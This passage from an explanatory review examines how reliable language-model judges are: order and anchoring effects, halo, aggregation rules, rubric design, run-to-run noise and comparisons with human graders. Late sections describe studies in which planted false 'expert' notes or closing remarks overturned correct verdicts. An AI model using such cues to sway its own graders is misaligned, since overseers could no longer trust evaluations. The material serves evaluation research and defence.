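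The trace's effect on the second answer varied across models and prompts. Strengthening the trace pushed the second answer the opposite way for at most 21% of questions in three base models, but for 14% to 49% in the versions trained to follow instructions, and for 96% in one later Qwen model. In that Qwen model, changing only the general instructions at the top of the prompt reversed how the model used the trace. Some shifts in the opposite direction are logical, since someone who calls chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. Armstrong didn't test grading, but the results make it plausible that the same earlier "pass" could help the next report with one judge or prompt and hurt it with another.

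### Several scores in one reply

Anchoring can also happen when a judge scores several qualities in the same reply. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores. A summary can be coherent and still misstate the article, so GPT-4's scores mostly failed to separate the two qualities.

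That comparison doesn't prove that the first score caused the second, because GPT-4 may have made one overall assessment that affected both. Changing the order is a better test. When GPT-3.5 scored coherence first, its coherence scores had a rank correlation of 0.400 with the experts' scores. The correlation was 0.359 when it scored coherence third and 0.368 when it scored coherence fourth. The decline is modest, but it suggests that earlier scores make later ones somewhat worse.

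Earlier scores may also explain part of the criterion-order effect that Xu and colleagues found in newer judges. Asking for each score in a separate call removes the earlier scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, separate calls halved the influence of a shared impression on the scores. The remaining half can't have come from earlier scores and may come from the essay itself, since the essay's overall quality can still affect the mark for one part when the judge reads the whole essay before each score.

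## The case against a single overall verdict on mixed findings

When the findings about a piece of work conflict and nobody has said how much each one counts, there may be no right overall verdict. On this view, a judge that gives one has to make up a rule for combining the findings, and its verdict changes because it makes up a different rule on different runs. This differs from random variation, order effects and anchors, which are ways for a judge to get a question wrong when it has a right answer.

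The overall verdict on the report with five findings depends on the rule for combining their scores. The findings score 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1, and the cutoff is 4.

| Rule for passing | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is at least 4 | 3.8 | Fail |
| The median is at least 4 | 5 | Pass |
| The lowest score is at least 4 | 1 | Fail |
| Most findings score at least 4 | 3 of 5 | Pass |

A sensible person might use any of these, and weighting the findings adds more options. If the serious fault counts for two-thirds as much as each of the other findings, the weighted mean is exactly 4 and the report passes, but with any higher weight on that fault it fails.

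Suppose a judge reads all five findings the same way every time, but goes by the majority on 60% of runs and by the mean on the other 40%. Two runs then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), although the judge has made no mistake about any finding. Taking the most common verdict over many runs would give a pass, but only because the judge uses the majority rule more often.

However, verdicts won't necessarily vary just because the judge has been given no rule. A judge could make up the same rule every time and fail the report on every run, so its verdict would be arbitrary but stable. The argument therefore needs evidence that the unstated rule changes between runs. The physics-marking study described earlier suggests that it does, because repeated marks usually matched when a marking scheme settled the answer and rarely matched on essays. But the essays were also marked on a 20-point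 scale, which leaves more room for small differences.

### How well criterion scores explain the overall verdict

Researchers can look for an unstated rule by having a judge score each criterion as well as the whole, then checking whether the criterion scores predict the overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues did this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), using four judges on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Each judge compared each answer with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considered how much each criterion should count for that kind of request and gave an overall verdict. All six judgments used the same five-step scale, from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other.

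Feuer and colleagues then looked for the weights that best reproduced the overall verdicts:

overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error

The explained share is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the total squared variation in the overall verdicts. A judge that always used the same weighted sum would score 100%. A more flexible formula added squares and products of the scores, so it could capture a rule such as "style counts only if the answer is correct". This formula explained at most 4 percentage points more.

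Even with the flexible formula, the criterion scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The unexplained share was 52% for QwQ-32B when it reasoned before answering and about 60% when it didn't. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 71% with reasoning and about 90% without.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their own rubric. Their figures fit a changing rule but could also have other causes. The prompt told the judge to adapt the weights to the request, so a formula with one set of weights for all 500 requests wouldn't fully explain even a perfectly consistent judge's verdicts. The software also recorded a tie whenever it couldn't read a verdict, which would look like incoherence. And the analysis compares verdicts on different requests, so it can't show that the rule changes when a judge sees the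 same request twice.

Separate scores are also vulnerable to the halo effect, in which one general impression influences every rating. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a soldier highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on all the others. In Feuer and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, even though a concise answer needn't be correct or safe. If criterion scores are that closely correlated, applying a stated rule to them mostly reproduces the general impression it was supposed to replace.

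These two results seem to conflict, because an impression strong enough to make five scores nearly identical should also determine the overall verdict, yet the scores explain that verdict poorly. The most likely reason is that the correlations describe how the criteria rank whole models, and averaging over hundreds of requests removes most of the noise in single verdicts. Better models also tend to write answers that are better on every criterion, so some of the correlation is probably real. The halo effect on any one answer may therefore be much weaker than the correlation of 0.93 suggests.

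Human raters show halo too. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of essay marking, measured halo as the correlation between a rater's scores on different qualities, after accounting for how good the essay was and how strict the rater was. Its planned comparison suggested that judges had more halo than trained human raters, but the judges and the people had marked different essays in different languages. When both marked the same two sets of essays on the same qualities, the median judge had less halo than either human rater. On the first set, the median judge had a halo of 0.19 and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. The study leaves open whether judges or people have more halo, because the human figures also changed a lot with the method of calculation.

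### Separate criteria and a stated rule

The proposed remedy is a rubric with a stated aggregation rule. Besides the holistic and analytic rubrics described earlier, the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes atomic rubrics, which ask only yes-or-no questions. With these, the judge decides only whether something is true, such as whether the main figure is wrong, and the aggregation rule determines how much it matters.

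Research on human judgment reached a similar conclusion long before language models. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as whether a patient would recover, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that the exact weights often matter little, and that a formula giving every factor equal weight can still beat expert judgment. In the 1950s Daniel Kahneman had Israeli army interviewers score recruits on six traits, one at a time. The total predicted later performance better than the overall judgments interviewers had previously made. An intuitive overall rating was also useful if the interviewer gave it after the separate scores. These studies all checked predictions against outcomes that could be measured later. The quality of a mixed report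 usually has no such outcome, so the research is better evidence for using a consistent rule than for using any particular one.

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, comes close to isolating the effect of the rule. Three judges from different companies assessed 16 models in two ways, both times with a list of about 13 yes-or-no criteria per conversation. In one, the judge used the list as guidance and gave a single score from 1 to 10. In the other, it answered every question, and software calculated the share of criteria that the response met. The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models when they used single scores, but to 14 when they gave yes-or-no answers.

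Malaquias Junior and colleagues then removed about a third of the criteria, and the judges agreed on all 16 ranks. That figure is less convincing than the 14 ranks they agreed on before, because the filtering used the same judges' verdicts on the same models. For example, it removed criteria that the two best-scoring models failed and the worst one passed. Some of the improvement to 14 may also come from finer scoring, since a share of 13 criteria has more possible values than a whole number from 1 to 10. The single scores had also produced very similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.986. The result suggests that a stated rule makes rankings depend less on the choice of judge, but it doesn't show whether one judge would repeat its verdict on the same response.

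*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted sum like the one in *LifeSearch*, with 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions and weights from −5 to 5. It adds partial credit, so the judge decides whether a report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). The software then divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights.

Suppose a rubric for the report with five findings gives a weight of 3 to each of the three strengths and to the middling point, and −5 to the serious fault. The report satisfies three criteria, partially satisfies one and commits the fault, so its score is (3 + 3 + 3 + 1.5 − 5) / 12, or 0.46. With a weight of −2 for the fault, the score would be 0.71. People can still disagree about how much the fault should count, but they settle the weight once, in writing, and then apply it to every report.

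A weighted sum also hides which kinds of criteria a report failed. Sharma and colleagues note that a score of 60% could mean a report has dangerous gaps in its core requirements or only lacks polish. They therefore reserve weights of 4 and 5, positive or negative, for criteria they call mandatory. Even so, a report can still make up for failing a mandatory criterion by satisfying enough others.

Sharma and colleagues also compared two-level with three-level grading. They measured agreement between judges and human experts using macro F1, which averages accuracy across the possible verdicts and equals 1 for perfect agreement. With three levels, agreement was between 0.53 and 0.57, depending on the judge and the system that wrote the reports. With two levels, it was between 0.72 and 0.76, a gain of nearly 20 percentage points. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making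 the grades more informative.

The gain looks larger than it is. The researchers recoded the judges' existing verdicts, counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", so any disagreement between those two levels disappeared. Random verdicts would also score higher with two levels (about 0.50) than with three (about 0.33) if all levels were equally common. Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, the average rises from about 0.32 to 0.46. That is still an improvement, and it fits the idea that people and judges differ most over the boundary between "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied".

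The wording of the criteria mattered just as much. Adding short examples raised two-level agreement by 1 to 3 points, but when a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, agreement fell by about 20 points. Splitting a question into vague parts may therefore be worse than leaving it whole.

### When an overall judgment does better

Splitting can also make a judge less accurate. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. In the split version, the judge broke the candidate into separate claims and checked each against the reference. In the holistic version, it considered correctness, completeness, unsupported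 detail and style together. The instructions for the two versions were similar in length.

The test used 400 candidate answers from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several answers, QAMPARI has questions whose answers are long lists, and TruthfulQA has questions that people often answer with misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, with the split version first.

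| Judge | ASQA (split / holistic) | QAMPARI (split / holistic) | TruthfulQA (split / holistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 / 85.0 | 97.5 / 99.3 | 97.5 / 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 / 81.0 | 96.3 / 99.5 | 97.5 / 94.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 / 72.0 | 92.8 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 96.8 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 / 69.8 | 95.3 / 99.3 | 96.3 / 93.0 |

Holistic judging was better by 7 to 16 points on ASQA and by 2 to 7 on QAMPARI, and it used fewer tokens on both. On TruthfulQA, splitting did slightly better for every judge, but the difference was statistically clear only for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite.

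Judges that split an answer into claims probably miss omissions because the list of claims doesn't include what the answer left out. An answer that gives half the reference correctly passes every check, so the judge calls it fully supported. When GPT-4.1 split ASQA's incomplete answers into claims, it recognised only 16% of them as incomplete. In a smaller test, explicitly asking the judge to check completeness when splitting didn't close the gap. On TruthfulQA, the wrong answers contradict the reference, and checking claims one by one is a good way to find contradictions.

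The result reversed when the judge split the reference instead, listing its claims and checking whether the candidate covered each one. Accuracy on ASQA rose to 97.5% for Opus 4.6, 93.3% for GPT-4.1 and 86.8% for Gemini Flash Lite, well above holistic judging. The ASQA result is therefore evidence against using criteria that omit what the verdict depends on, not against using separate criteria in general.

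Even this advantage depends on what counts as a right answer. Zhang created the incomplete answers automatically by keeping half of the reference's answers. Zhang then relabelled 60 candidates by hand and accepted nine of the incomplete ones as correct enough. Against these labels, each judge got one or two more verdicts right by splitting the candidate than by judging holistically, and splitting the reference came last. The sample is tiny and has only one human rater, but it shows that changing the standard can reverse the order of the methods.

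The study is also a weak test of the remedy in the previous section. In every version, the judge gave the final verdict itself, so no program applied a rule to the separate checks. The reply format put the verdict before the list of claims, so a judge that filled in the fields in order gave its verdict before writing down any checks. And the holistic judge had a defined standard to apply, unlike a judge that must decide how much one serious fault matters.

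In a small test of closing remarks, Zhang added a sentence to the end of each candidate answer saying that it contained some stylistic filler that shouldn't change its factual content. On 50 ASQA answers, this changed 1 of Opus 4.6's verdicts and 3 of GPT-4.1's in the split version, and 2 of Opus 4.6's and 5 of GPT-4.1's in the holistic version. Fewer verdicts changed in the split version, as supporters of separate criteria would expect, but the numbers are too small to establish a difference. Without reruns of the unaltered answers for comparison, noise could explain all the changes.

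### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once

An evaluator who uses separate criteria still has to decide whether to send them in separate calls or in one prompt. Separate calls roughly halved the halo in the essay study, and they prevent the effects of criterion order described earlier. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found little difference in accuracy between the two methods. Three inexpensive judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) gave 5,003 verdicts on single criteria, first in separate calls and then with the whole rubric in one prompt. The work they judged came from nine human-labelled datasets, including chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies.

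Only four of the 27 comparisons between the two methods showed a clear difference in accuracy. The whole-rubric method was about 6 points better for Luna and Gemini on essays by English learners. Separate calls were about 5 points better for Luna on long answers to questions, and for Gemini on assistant replies. Only the essay results remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The judges had been much too strict on those essays, and Luna and Gemini became less strict when they saw the whole rubric, which may explain the gain. Without the essays, the average difference for each judge was about 1 point or less.

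Two methods can be similarly accurate and still give different verdicts. On a sample of work that the judges reassessed, switching methods changed about 23% of Luna's verdicts, 22% of DeepSeek's and 11% of Gemini's. Repeating the whole-rubric prompt changed 14%, 12% and 7%, so more than half of the apparent effect was probably noise. The two methods also ran eight days apart, so a model update could have contributed to the rest.

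Separate calls needed nearly five times as many requests, but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. A whole-rubric prompt therefore saves only a modest amount. On this evidence, the reason to use separate calls is to keep one score from influencing another, since they don't reliably make judges more accurate.

### When every criterion must pass

A stated rule can also make the verdict unstable. Suppose a report has to satisfy all of 20 independent criteria, and the judge has a 98% chance of giving the same answer to each one on a second run. The chance that all 20 answers stay the same is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, so a report that passed every criterion the first time would fail about a third of the time on the second run. If the answers tended to change together, the 67% figure would be higher, but it couldn't exceed 98%.

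The rule is unstable mainly for good work. A report that fails three criteria on the first run would pass the second only if all three answers changed, a chance of 8 in a million. Relaxing the rule to require only 18 of the 20 criteria would make a large difference for the good report, which would then pass the second run more than 99% of the time.

An evaluator can still treat a serious fault as disqualifying without requiring perfection everywhere else. If any serious fault means a fail and minor criteria need an average of 80%, the report with five findings fails because it has a serious fault on one criterion. If the judge identifies that fault in 98% of repeat runs, the report fails in at least 98% of them, however much the other answers vary.

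*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do scientific research, uses a strict rule for overall validity. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and specified what a successful one must contain. Nine agents attempted 15 of these projects. To be valid, a submission had to pass every criterion for integrity, completeness and scientific success, and none of the 135 submissions did. This is partly because the rule is strict. The judge counted 7% of GPT-6 Astra's 15 submissions as complete when every completeness criterion had to pass, and 53% when 90% of those criteria had to pass.

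Lee and colleagues then had two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each grade the same 52 submissions four times. The table shows how often all four runs agreed.

| What the four runs had to agree on | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The rating on one scientific or completeness criterion | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| The rating on one integrity criterion | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Whether the submission passed the integrity check | 86.5% | 69.2% |
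| The submission's overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Opus 5.5 was steadier than GPT-6 Astra on individual criteria but much less steady on whole submissions. Under an all-must-pass rule, a changed rating affects the result only if the submission passes everything else. Lee and colleagues infer that Opus 5.5 more often changed its ratings on criteria that decided the result, while GPT-6 Astra more often changed ratings on submissions that were failing anyway. GPT-6 Astra never rated a submission both honest and complete, so its four runs agreed perfectly on that question. A judge can look very consistent under this rule because it fails nearly everything, so an evaluator measuring a judge's steadiness needs to include work that might pass.

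The benchmark also compared the rubrics with the views of the scientists, who read some of the finished papers. The rubrics covered all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had achieved its goal, and the judge agreed with every one. They also covered 94% of the 133 weaknesses that the scientists would have raised as peer reviewers, and the judge agreed on 83% of those. But they covered only 75% of the 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and the judge agreed on 64% of those.

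Some of the missing criticisms were about a paper as a whole. One scientist complained that a paper didn't tell a story or guide the reader through its findings. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier research without explaining how it had led to the new method. Two criteria addressed this, and the judge rated the paper well on both because it discussed and compared the earlier methods at length. An evaluator could add a criterion about the missing explanation, but deciding whether a paper meets it requires the kind of broad judgment that separate criteria are meant to avoid.

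## The case that better judges outgrow the problem

The remaining explanation is that the particular judge is weak. On this view, much of the evidence so far comes from small or outdated models, and a current model with time to reason would give a stable verdict on the same five findings. A related argument against relying on people instead is that human graders disagree with one another at least as much.

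Several earlier results support the first claim. Llama 3.1 70B often contradicted itself between runs, while the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did on one benchmark. The two most accurate judges on JudgeBench rarely changed their choice when the answers swapped places, and larger models changed fewer decisions than smaller ones when items moved to new batches. But these results come from different tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model of the same generation as Haiku 4.5, was much less consistent on another benchmark.

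### Four recent judges on counselling sessions

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the scores of four leading models vary from run to run. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 18 Japanese-language counselling sessions in which language models played both counsellor and client. Each judge, set to its maximum reasoning effort, scored every session three times, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, on overall quality and on four skills from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Fifteen counselling experts also rated the sessions, and each session received 8 to 10 of their ratings.

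The table shows the intraclass correlation for a single run, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between sessions rather than between runs. It equals 1 when every run gives the same scores.

| Quality scored | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging talk of change | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Softening talk against change | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
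| Partnership | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Empathy | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Overall quality | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Reliability can be low even when scores don't vary much more between runs. The correlation also drops when a judge gives every session a similar score, because the noise is then large relative to the differences between sessions. Opus 4.8 had a reliability of 0.90 for partnership and 0.33 for softening talk against change, but its reported averages and spreads imply run-to-run standard deviations of about 0.19 and 0.25 points. For overall quality, the same calculation gives 0.15 to 0.18 points for all four judges. Those scores are steady, but even this much noise can change a verdict close to the cutoff.

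The judges were also consistently lenient, scoring overall quality 1.17 to 1.93 points higher than the experts on average. The sessions came from three kinds of AI counsellor, and the experts' average for each kind was between 2.39 and 3.25. If the pass mark were 4, all three kinds would fail on the experts' scores, whereas ten of the judges' twelve averages would pass and the other two would miss by 0.03. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave one kind of counsellor full marks on all 18 occasions, so those scores were perfectly repeatable but couldn't be used to tell the sessions apart.

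Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct this, because the judges reversed the experts' ranking. The experts rated GPT-4 Turbo higher with a structured counselling prompt than with a minimal one, by 3.22 to 2.39. GPT-5.5 rated the minimal version higher, by 4.61 to 4.14, and so did Fable 5, by 4.44 to 3.97. The judges' rubric for overall quality covers acceptance, empathy and openness, so a warm session that rushes into advice can score well.

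Kiuchi and colleagues also ran three of the judges at lower reasoning effort. For all three, the gap between the judge's overall quality scores and the experts' was larger at maximum effort. For Opus 4.8, it grew from 0.83 to 1.17 points. This comparison measures leniency, so it doesn't show whether more reasoning makes a judge steadier.

A recent model can also be inconsistent on a harder task. In the earlier test on scientific research, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same overall grade in all four runs for only 58% of submissions.

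For a single expert, the intraclass correlation was between 0.03 and 0.26, far below any of the judges' figures. But the judges' figures compare a model with itself, while the experts' figures compare different people, who had no joint training in how to use the scales, so the gap doesn't show that the models are more reliable than people. A fair comparison would have each expert rate the same session twice.

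### The Thai bar exam

Human graders do disagree a lot. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2014, two independent committees reviewed the same 166 papers, and one rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) cites that experiment and compares people with models more directly.

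Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models marked the same 15 essays, five on each of three questions about partnerships and companies. Each had the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's essay, and gave a mark from 0 to 10. The main comparison is between the examiners and three models chosen in advance: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha within each panel. A negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

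| Essays | Three examiners | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Question 1 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Question 2 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| All except three disputed essays | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Across all 15 essays, the models agreed far more than the examiners did, though with so few essays the figures are uncertain (the 95% interval for the difference is 0.03 to 0.76). Nearly all the gap comes from three answers to the second question, on when a company is bound by a director's dealings with outsiders. The candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule. They left out the exception for people who act in good faith, which is decisive in the reference answer.

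Under the grading regulation, a correct conclusion gets 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. The regulation doesn't specify which category applies when the decisive section is missing. One examiner gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The three models gave them between 5.5 and 7. The models' explanations mentioned the missing section every time, so the models detected the same omission as the strict examiner but deducted less for it. This is a small example of the problem of mixed findings, since nobody had written down how much the omission should count.

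Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on the disputed essays, and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict reading, with marks of 1, 0.5 and 5.5. No model followed that reading on all three essays.

This agreement doesn't show that the lenient reading is correct. If the Bar Council ruled that leaving out the decisive section makes the reasoning unusable, nearly all the models would have been wrong. They may agree because they learned from similar text. A panel of models alone would also have hidden the gap in the regulation that the strict examiner's marks exposed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that developers often choose the judge that best matches a human panel's average, which filters out any judge that takes the minority view. With only three examiners, though, a two-to-one split is weak evidence of which view is more common in the profession.

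The models' advantage over people also depends on which models and people are compared. The 22 models on the lenient side had an alpha of 0.56 across all 15 essays, while the two lenient examiners had 0.76, about the same as the three leading models. Some agreement is also easy to achieve. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every essay either 3.5 or 7.5, and a judge that uses only two marks has fewer ways to contradict itself.

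### German law exams

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge could replace one human grader. They used 45 answers to German law cases: 15 by people, 15 by people with AI help and 15 by models. Each answer received three blind reviews from a pool of five graders, who used the same 100-point rubric as the judge, GPT-5.4 mini.

The highest and lowest of the three human scores differed by 23.9 points on average. That fits an earlier German study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and only 42% of the grades were within one point of that exam's average. In *BenGER*, the judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average human score and differed from it by 10.8 points on average. Cohen's kappa was 0.60 on whether an answer passed.

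The three graders' range of 23.9 points and the judge's average error of 10.8 points aren't directly comparable. If graders' scores follow a normal distribution, that range implies a standard deviation of about 14 points, and a fourth grader would differ from the average of the other three by about 13 points on average. By this rough estimate, the judge was slightly closer to the consensus than another person would have been.

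Nagl and colleagues also used a stricter replacement test. They left out each human grader in turn and checked whether the judge matched the remaining graders about as well as the omitted person did, with a small allowance because a judge is cheaper. A judge passed if it could replace at least half of the graders. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each replaced three of the five graders on the answers that people wrote, with or without AI help, while the other four judges failed. All six failed on the answers that models wrote.

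With five graders, one person can decide the result, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 mini's share runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The failure on model-written answers matters more than the narrow pass, because language-model judges mostly grade other models' output.

The Thai and German studies support the claim that people often disagree with each other as much as a good judge disagrees with them. They don't show how consistently one person marks, because nobody marked the same answer twice. An examiner who always gives 1 for a missing section is consistent, even though colleagues give different marks.

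### Judges that check the work themselves

A better judge might gather its own evidence, by running code or opening a database, so that its verdict depends less on the wording of the prompt. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with four judges that had such tools. The judges decided whether AI agents had completed tasks such as fixing software, managing files and searching the web. Automatic checks determined the correct answers.

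Each judge assessed each case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task, and it affected every judge on all five datasets.

In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge opened the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there and passed the work. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the work.

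Brown and colleagues had three models classify the harmful changes by comparing the judge's work with and without the note. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges under test. In 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful changes and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon. The two Claude judges also changed more verdicts on cases they had investigated for longer, but the investigation may not be the cause, because difficult cases take longer and are probably easier to overturn.

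Some of the changes must be noise. If a judge gives its usual verdict on 80% of runs, a new majority of three will differ from that verdict about 10% of the time. Noise could therefore largely explain the result for a weaker note, in which a reviewer who had "only skimmed" the work thought it might be incomplete. That note overturned roughly one correct verdict in ten. The expert's note had a real effect, at least on Sonnet 4.6. It overturned 18% of that judge's correct verdicts, but only 5% after the researchers added a warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable, so noise probably accounts for at most 5 of those 18 percentage points.

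A judge can reasonably give some weight to an expert's opinion when it can't tell that the opinion is false. The same note also led Sonnet 4.6 to correct 30% of its wrong verdicts, but with the warning it corrected only 12%. Deferring is harder to defend when the judge has just counted the rows.

The note had about the same effect in the general instructions at the top of the prompt as in a final message, and about half the effect in the middle of the agent's work. A closing remark that states a verdict could therefore sway even a judge that has checked the work.

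### Judges that trust an incomplete record

An incomplete record can also be a misleading signal. In another November study, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to spot answers that cited an internet technical standard after a newer one had replaced it. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but nothing that mentioned the replacement. Some versions of the prompt added a line from an official-looking but incomplete record of which standards were still in force.

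With a complete record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so the record listed 24 outdated standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
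| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Noise can't explain the drop. When the record was added, the judges together lost 57 correct findings and gained none of the 20 they had missed from the documents alone. A second random choice of deleted entries, half of which were also in the first, gave a similar result. The drop was nearly as large when the record stated only, and correctly, that "no replacement" was recorded.

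The warning seems to have led three of the judges to disregard the record more than to weigh it against the documents. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct answers that cited an older standard which a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of these when it saw only the documents, to none when it also saw the incomplete record, and to 8 again when the warning was added. The record was right about all 48, so a judge that weighed both sources should still have avoided these errors.

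In a follow-up test, the researchers let judges report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, although it had earlier passed 23 of them without comment. The other judges reported a conflict for three at most. Some of Gemini's failures therefore came from a reply format that gave it no way to report a conflict.

### Better information inside the judge than in its verdict

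*Opening LLM Judges*, the study that traced position bias to particular attention heads, looked for a similar gap inside the models. Its main test used pairs in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 open-weight judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance, even after the researchers averaged over both answer orders to cancel position bias.

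The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the human labels without changing the judges. The probe was right 84.6% of the time, but that figure overstates how much information about quality the judges' activity contains, because always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on these pairs. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

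That remaining advantage suggests that part of a judge's error comes from turning an assessment into a verdict. If so, a newer model could understand the work better and still give an unreliable verdict. When the researchers used probes, the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest quarters of the judges also fell from 17 points to 8 across eight benchmarks, so some weak judges had more useful information than their verdicts showed.

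There are two reasons for caution. First, the probe learned from the same benchmark's human labels, which the judge never saw, and finding a signal inside a model doesn't show that the model used it. Second, the gain was concentrated on benchmarks where surface features such as length strongly predict the right answer. On JudgeBench, the probe was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the order-averaged verdicts. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, which is closer to grading a report with five findings, the probe had no advantage.

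### Testing successive generations

The claim that judges are outgrowing the problem describes a trend, but most of the evidence compares different models on different tasks. Norman and colleagues ran many judges on the same pairs but switched off or limited their reasoning. Kiuchi and colleagues allowed full reasoning but only repeated identical prompts. Neither study shows whether newer judges that reason at length are less sensitive to presentation.

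A better test would give the same reports with mixed findings to successive models from several companies, with reasoning switched on. It would first run each judge several times on identical prompts to measure its noise. It would then reorder the findings, word them more confidently, change the closing remark, and attach an earlier verdict. If newer judges are less susceptible to these changes, the shifts in their verdicts beyond noise should shrink with each generation. If only the noise shrinks, newer judges are giving biased verdicts more consistently.

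Newer models may find old test cases easy and change fewer verdicts only because fewer cases are close, so the experimenter should compare judges on reports that each one scores near its own cutoff. Some reports should also contain a planted fault that ought to change the verdict, because a judge that passes everything would otherwise look ideal. To test the claim about people, the experimenter would have human graders mark the same reports twice, a few weeks apart, with the findings reordered in some of them the second time.

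## What repetition, panels, reordering and warnings remove

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs produces the judge's usual verdict more consistently, so if that verdict is wrong, voting makes the error more frequent. Suppose a favourable closing line makes a judge pass a failing report on 70% of runs. The majority of 11 runs will then pass the report 92% of the time. Two such majorities would disagree only 14% of the time, compared with 42% for two single runs.

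Other remedies are just as specific. Swapping two answers does nothing about tone, and deleting an old score does nothing about noise.

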